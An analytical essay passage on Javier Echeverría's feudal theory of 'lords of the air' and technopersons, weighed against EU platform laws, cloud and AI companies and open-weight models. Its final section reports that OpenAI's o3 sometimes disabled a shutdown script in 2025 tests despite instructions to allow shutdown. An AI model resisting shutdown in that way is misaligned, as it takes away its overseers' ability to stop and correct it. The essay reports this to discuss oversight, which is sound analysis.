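In October 2000, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, held something close to the true electronic vote. It let users around the world elect five of its directors, one for each of five regions, and about 34,000 people voted. To stop anyone from voting twice, ICANN posted a code to each voter's home address. It gave up direct elections within two years. The episode supports Echeverría's view that such elections are hard to organise. It also suggests that the citizens of Telépolis would still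 need the addresses and documents of the second environment, and so would still need states.

Echeverría proposes that users organise each activity democratically, much as trade unions and scientific societies have organised by occupation, and later join these sectors in a federation. This would avoid a single worldwide electorate. Organising by sector is the most practical part of the proposal, because many online communities already govern themselves, but it works best where the members run the network. The owners of a commercial service have no obvious reason to join the federation, even though their users need it most.

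### From the summits to resistance

At the end of 2000, Echeverría called for a new social contract that would include states, citizens and, above all, the lords of the air. By 2003 he was asking for transnational laws, bodies able to enforce them and a new version of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He noted that the lords of the air, unlike states, had not signed the original.

The United Nations held its World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Companies and civic groups attended alongside governments, so it was a rare chance to negotiate something like Echeverría's contract. It produced declarations and a discussion forum that cannot bind anyone. *Tecno-Estados, infoesfera y tecnopolítica* (Echeverría and Almendros, 2020) treats the summits as a failure and as evidence that states had been passive at best while power moved elsewhere.

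In *Tecnopersonas* (2020), a book mainly about people and machines that depend on digital technology, Echeverría and Almendros adapt the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights so that it applies in networks as well as territories. Granados Mateo (2021), who reviewed the book, quotes one of their additions, which gives people their rights regardless of their place of access or their cognitive and technological abilities. He compares the result with a University of Deusto declaration that includes rights to internet access, to control of one's digital identity and to decide what happens to it after death. Echeverría and Almendros emphasize law more than Deusto does. They want public laws in the networks to replace the terms of use that each lord of the air imposes through a private contract.

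In the article, Echeverría and Almendros have given up on states, which they argue have lost so much power that protest against them no longer works. Unions of states, they say, have done no better. Protest on social networks also fails, in their view, because the companies profit from the attention it attracts. They conclude that effective resistance has to oppose the platforms themselves. Such politics cannot be parliamentary, they say, though it should be able to be democratic. This differs greatly from the House of Commons that Echeverría imagined in 2000.

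The book and the article came out in the same year, and the article describes the situation at the end of 2018, so it seems unlikely that law was tried first and resistance adopted when it failed. Echeverría seems to have kept both ideas since. A 2023 exhibition text from CentroCentro, a cultural centre in Madrid, lists both Telépolis and collective resistance by citizens among the concepts he contributed.

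The article's claim that states are weak is hard to reconcile with its proposal to rewrite the 1948 Declaration. The Declaration was not a binding treaty, and it gained legal force through later treaties, constitutions and courts, all of which depend on states. If states are as weak as the article says, a new version will not restrain companies, and if states can enforce it, the article is wrong about their weakness. Having the lords sign it does not help either, because someone would still have to make them comply.

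The claim that states are powerless is the weaker half of the argument. A company can close a user's account without help, but it goes to a state's court to collect a debt or stop a rival from copying its data. National law can also reach its offices and staff, as well as the cables and data centres of E3, as later platform laws assume. The summits are poor evidence that states are powerless. In Tunis, many governments wanted to end the United States' supervision of ICANN, and the United States refused. That part of the failure came from one state's strength and from disagreement among the others.

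Resistance could still help bring about laws. Echeverría's own medieval comparison suggests this, since towns won charters by pressuring their rulers. In Castile, however, many charters came from kings who had their own reasons to strengthen towns against the nobility. Users who pressure a platform would likewise do better with a public authority on their side, but the article advises against seeking one.

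The two approaches also differ on whether individuals must be identifiable. Echeverría and Almendros call anonymity the political condition of freedom online, whereas an election needs a roll of identified people who each vote once. Polling stations reconcile the two by checking voters' names and keeping their choices secret, but this depends on a public authority that keeps the roll and guards the ballot box.

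## What the theory says about platforms and AI

By 2020 Echeverría was also calling the lords of the air "lords of the clouds". A digital cloud is a company's stock of computers and storage, which customers reach over a network. *Ética y uso cotidiano de las redes sociales*, an article Echeverría and Almendros wrote after *Tecnopersonas*, uses both names for the same companies, but the new one draws attention to a different source of power. The managers of a social network record everything its users do and delete whatever their rules forbid.

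This helps tighten the loose definition of 1999. A company that holds someone's photographs, messages and contacts has power over that person, no matter who laid the cable. But the old definition is still used alongside the new name. Di Gregori (2024), reviewing the Argentine edition of *Tecnopersonas*, still finds electricity companies among the lords "of the Air or of the Clouds".

Echeverría explained in *La nube no es gratis en absoluto* (Diario de Navarra, 2020) that the cloud seems ethereal and free but uses an enormous amount of energy.

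### Three kinds of technoperson

Echeverría and Almendros describe the clouds as factories of "technopersons", of which they distinguish three kinds. The first is a human who depends on digital technology for many everyday actions. The second is a robot or software, such as the bots that keep a social network running. The third is a fictional or mythical figure, such as a robot from a film, that circulates in the networks and serves as a model for the other two.

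According to Ambrosini's review, *Javier Echeverría's Perspective* (2023), the category of technopersons even includes the virus that causes COVID-19, because the virus was also present in the networks as a source of fear and rumour. The category is this broad because Echeverría and Almendros define technopersons by what they do in E3, regardless of what they are made of.

Their article describes a user's technoperson in three steps. It is first a profile, a mask that the user can edit. On a closer look, it is what the user does in the network, including what the user could do there but doesn't. Finally, it is the data that all this leaves behind. For example, the data show whom the user has stopped talking to, which is a good clue to quarrels not mentioned in the profile.

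People are technopersons to different degrees, depending on how much technology mediates their lives. Someone whose only digital possession is a bank card is barely a technoperson, while a courier who gets every job, route and payment from an app is one for most of the working day. One human can also have several technopersons, one in each network.

The book calls technopersons "heteroconscious", from the Greek word for "other". Modern philosophers commonly took self-awareness to be what makes someone a person. A technoperson has no self-awareness, and only others, such as the company that analyses the data, can be aware of it. Di Gregori adds that these data systems work outside the will and awareness of the people they are attached to. Echeverría and Almendros infer, as a hypothesis, that technopersons have no moral autonomy either.

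But the first kind of technoperson is a human being, and human beings are self-aware. The claim makes sense only if the technoperson is the layer of data attached to the human, as the article's third step describes it. This reading explains how a technoperson can outlive its user, and how a company can sell access to it without the user noticing. It also changes the feudal comparison, because the companies cast as lords make part of what they rule.

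José Luis Granados Mateo, who admired the book, objected to its excess of "techno-" words. He thought the authors had argued rigorously for "technoperson" but doubted that the rest were equally necessary. Their article adds techno-friendships and techno-commandments, and it calls smartphones "technothieves" of data. In *Tecnodiversidad*, Echeverría (2024) defends the prefix as a productive way to create concepts and grants that some will prove useless. A reasonable test is whether the new word supports a conclusion that the old one doesn't. "Technoperson" passes because the record and the human can differ, whereas "technothief" only means that phones collect data their owners never meant to give away.

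### Echeverría on AI

Echeverría's view of AI was hopeful at first. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybercities and Technosocieties* (2017), he and Raúl Tabarés treated it as part of the technical support for Telépolis. They also argued that the online world would have no shared public space until public organisations promoted and maintained one. Only a year or so later, he and Almendros gave up on states.

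The tone had changed by November 2018, when Echeverría gave a lecture in Madrid, later published as *Ensimismarnos* (Echeverría, 2019). In it he names AI as a threat to intimacy, specifically the AI promoted by transhumanists, who want to use technology to take human beings beyond their present limits. He mainly criticizes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom he accuses of denying free will and of justifying the management of intimate data by large companies, which would leave no intimacy in the networks. This is a harsh reading of *Homo Deus*, which describes a creed of data worship and ends with the question of whether life is really just data processing. The worry about who holds the data doesn't depend on Harari, however, and Echeverría responds to it by claiming a right to intimacy for technopersons too.

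In August 2026 Echeverría was in Montevideo for a university event on AI. Barrios (2026), in *“Somos tecnosiervos” y “en el espacio electrónico no hay libertad”*, reports that he described people's relationship with the big technology companies as feudal and called users "technovassals" and "technoserfs". He told her that electronic space has no freedom and is a system of domination, and that it now rules in war and in major strategic decisions. These remarks are about electronic space as a whole, not AI specifically.

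They go further than the article with Almendros, which grants that Facebook leaves its users full freedom in their beliefs, interests and affections. The article argues that people feel free online because of this, while the company dictates the technical rules under which they meet. This is a narrower and more believable kind of domination than a complete lack of freedom.

### A test in European law

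The feudal argument depends on the premise that no public authority limits the lords. Ambrosini reports the strongest form of this premise, that the third environment has networks but no states. Echeverría and Almendros argue that a network's managers hold legislative, executive and judicial power over users, with no separation between the three, because they make the rules, apply them and judge who has broken them. But they acknowledge in the same article that the company's rules apply in addition to the laws of states. How much such laws can limit platforms has become easier to judge since 2022, when the European Union adopted two laws aimed at them.

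The Digital Services Act deals mainly with the judicial power. A platform that closes an account has to give the user its reasons. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and can take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national authority. The platform can ignore that body's decision, but the user can still go to court. *Tecnopersonas* had proposed something similar. Di Gregori lists independent judicial bodies for E3 among the measures the book proposes. The Act changes the legislative power much less. Companies still write their own terms, though they must respect fundamental rights when they enforce them. Those with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks of their services and undergo outside audits.

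The Digital Markets Act applies to the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Before the law, anyone who wanted to write to a friend on WhatsApp needed a WhatsApp account and had to accept the terms of Meta, its owner. Among other duties, the law requires Meta to let competing messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask, without weakening the encryption. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with users of two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket.

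Someone on BirdyChat can now message friends on WhatsApp without being Meta's vassal. They still need some provider, so Echeverría's first premise survives, but that provider no longer has to be Meta. The second premise, that the lords set the terms, is also weaker, because Meta now has to deal with competitors on conditions that a regulator can review. Meta still keeps some control. WhatsApp users have to switch the feature on, and most people have never heard of either service. The duty to connect voice and video calls takes effect only in 2027, and social networks, where people lose most by leaving, have no such duty.

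The Commission also fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, and X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December. Meta's fine came to about half a day of its revenue, so the change in its conduct matters more. Meta had told Europeans to accept the use of their personal data for advertising or pay a monthly fee. The Commission found that this was not the free choice the law requires, and Meta agreed to offer, from January 2026, an option that uses less data. Echeverría's favourite example is the "I accept" button, and in this case a public authority changed the terms on offer.

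The AI Act of 2024 does less for users. Companies that offer general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules since August 2026. Companies owe most of these duties to regulators and to businesses that build on the models, so someone who dislikes a chatbot's rules gains little. *Poder y política de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Cabrera Altieri, Rovira Sancho and Carrasco-Campos, 2025), the introduction to a journal issue on AI and power, summarises a study of ChatGPT under EU law by Guillermo Prieto-Viertel and Raúl Tabarés, Echeverría's co-author in 2017. The study concludes that the rules don't specifically address generative AI and leave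 companies too much freedom in moderating what it produces.

The premise is therefore false in the EU if it means that no public authority limits the lords. The weaker claim that the limits are partial and came late, and that users have no vote on the rules, is correct. Echeverría expected E3 to make territory matter less, but users' rights still depend a good deal on where they live. A WhatsApp user in Montevideo has no right to the connection that one in Madrid can switch on, although both use the same network.

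The companies also have government backing. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Companies that need their own government's help against foreign regulators are not the independent lords that the 1999 lecture describes.

### AI companies and the three struggles

In 1999 Echeverría described the lords of the air as fighting over networks, information and users. His scheme can be extended to AI companies by replacing networks with computing power, though he did not make this extension himself.

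Few companies can afford to build the data centres, full of specialised chips, where large models are trained and run. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Most AI developers have to rent from one of them. OpenAI, a lord to the people who use ChatGPT, agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and a week later it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI can bargain because it spends so much, and having two suppliers helps, but smaller developers have no such leverage. One remedy in *Tecnopersonas* is a publicly run cloud. The EU's public supercomputers, which give start-ups some free computing time, are a modest version of it.

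The struggle over data fits the theory only in part. Chatbot users resemble televassals when a company changes its terms. For instance, in August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer chatbot to let it train models on their conversations, with the switch set to "on" by default. But developers also train on books, articles and web pages whose authors may never have opened an account. Authors without one have accepted no terms and do not depend on the service, so they are not vassals in Echeverría's sense. They object that developers took their work, and the feudal argument does not cover that complaint.

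OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving a social network because users don't leave friends behind, and Europeans who leave can ask for a copy of their conversations. But people become more dependent when they get used to one model or build a business on it. OpenAI, the lord in this case, removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. Users had no right to keep it, but they protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026.

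That could not have happened to someone with their own copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained numerical values so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer can't withdraw or alter the copy, or see what the user types. The smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Such models are an exception to the rule that nobody can act in E3 without a lord's continuing service.

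The theory explains the limits of this exception well. The largest open models need more hardware than a household owns, so most people who use them rent it, often from the same cloud companies. A downloaded model also stays as it was on the day of release. Few users could train its successor, so most depend on a company's decision to keep publishing, as Echeverría's point about renewal suggests.

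Governments also have more power over AI companies than the feudal comparison suggests. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, with clearer information about how it used data and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Since 2022 the United States has decided which advanced chips American firms may sell to China. States can control computing power especially easily because the chips come from a few factories.

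### Influence and resemblance

Many people now describe AI in terms close to Javier Echeverría's, but the similarity does not necessarily show his influence. Cabrera Altieri and colleagues, for example, say that AI is in the hands of "technofeudal lords", an idea they take from Varoufakis and the Ecuadorian-Mexican philosopher Bolívar Echeverría. Bolívar Echeverría wrote in 1997, two years before *Los señores del aire* appeared, that rent was passing from the lords of the land to the lords of technology.

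*El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA* (Del Castillo, 2026) is an interview with a philosopher on the United Nations' panel of 40 AI experts who wants to take back control from the "tech bros", not from AI. In *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, Diéguez (2026) argues that the real danger is the elite that controls AI, and that this elite stirs up fear of the apocalypse so that governments will leave it alone. Both views resemble Echeverría's, but this isn't evidence of his influence, since people who watch the same few companies could have reached them independently. The EU laws aren't evidence of it either, since their stated grounds are fair competition and fundamental rights.

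The theory's documented influence is academic and mostly in the Spanish-speaking world. Philosophers in Spain and Argentina reviewed *Tecnopersonas*, the book had an Argentine edition in 2023, and the event in Montevideo brought Echeverría into a discussion of AI. Tabarés's work on ChatGPT is the closest link to a debate about rules, though a shared co-author doesn't show that the theory shaped the study.

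### Systems that act against their owners

Echeverría's theory is about domination by the owners of systems. Much of the research on AI risk is instead about the danger that a system will pursue something its owners never wanted and that they will be unable to stop it. In tests that Palisade Research ran in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 sometimes disabled the script that was meant to shut it down, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

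*Tecnopersonas* counts robots and software as technopersons, which would include such a system, but the category doesn't help much here because Echeverría and Almendros treat bots as instruments that create value for the companies. They also hypothesize that technopersons lack self-awareness and moral autonomy, but this isn't reassuring, because a program can do harm without either. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, spread much faster than its author had intended and disabled thousands of machines.

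Diéguez's contrast between the elite and AI itself is therefore a false choice. A company can dominate its users and also fail to control its models, and its dominance can make that failure worse. If outsiders may not inspect a model, they cannot discover that the company has lost control of it. The public authority that Echeverría demands for E3 would help with inspection, but it would also need a reliable way to tell whether a model will obey, which a theory of who governs whom cannot provide.
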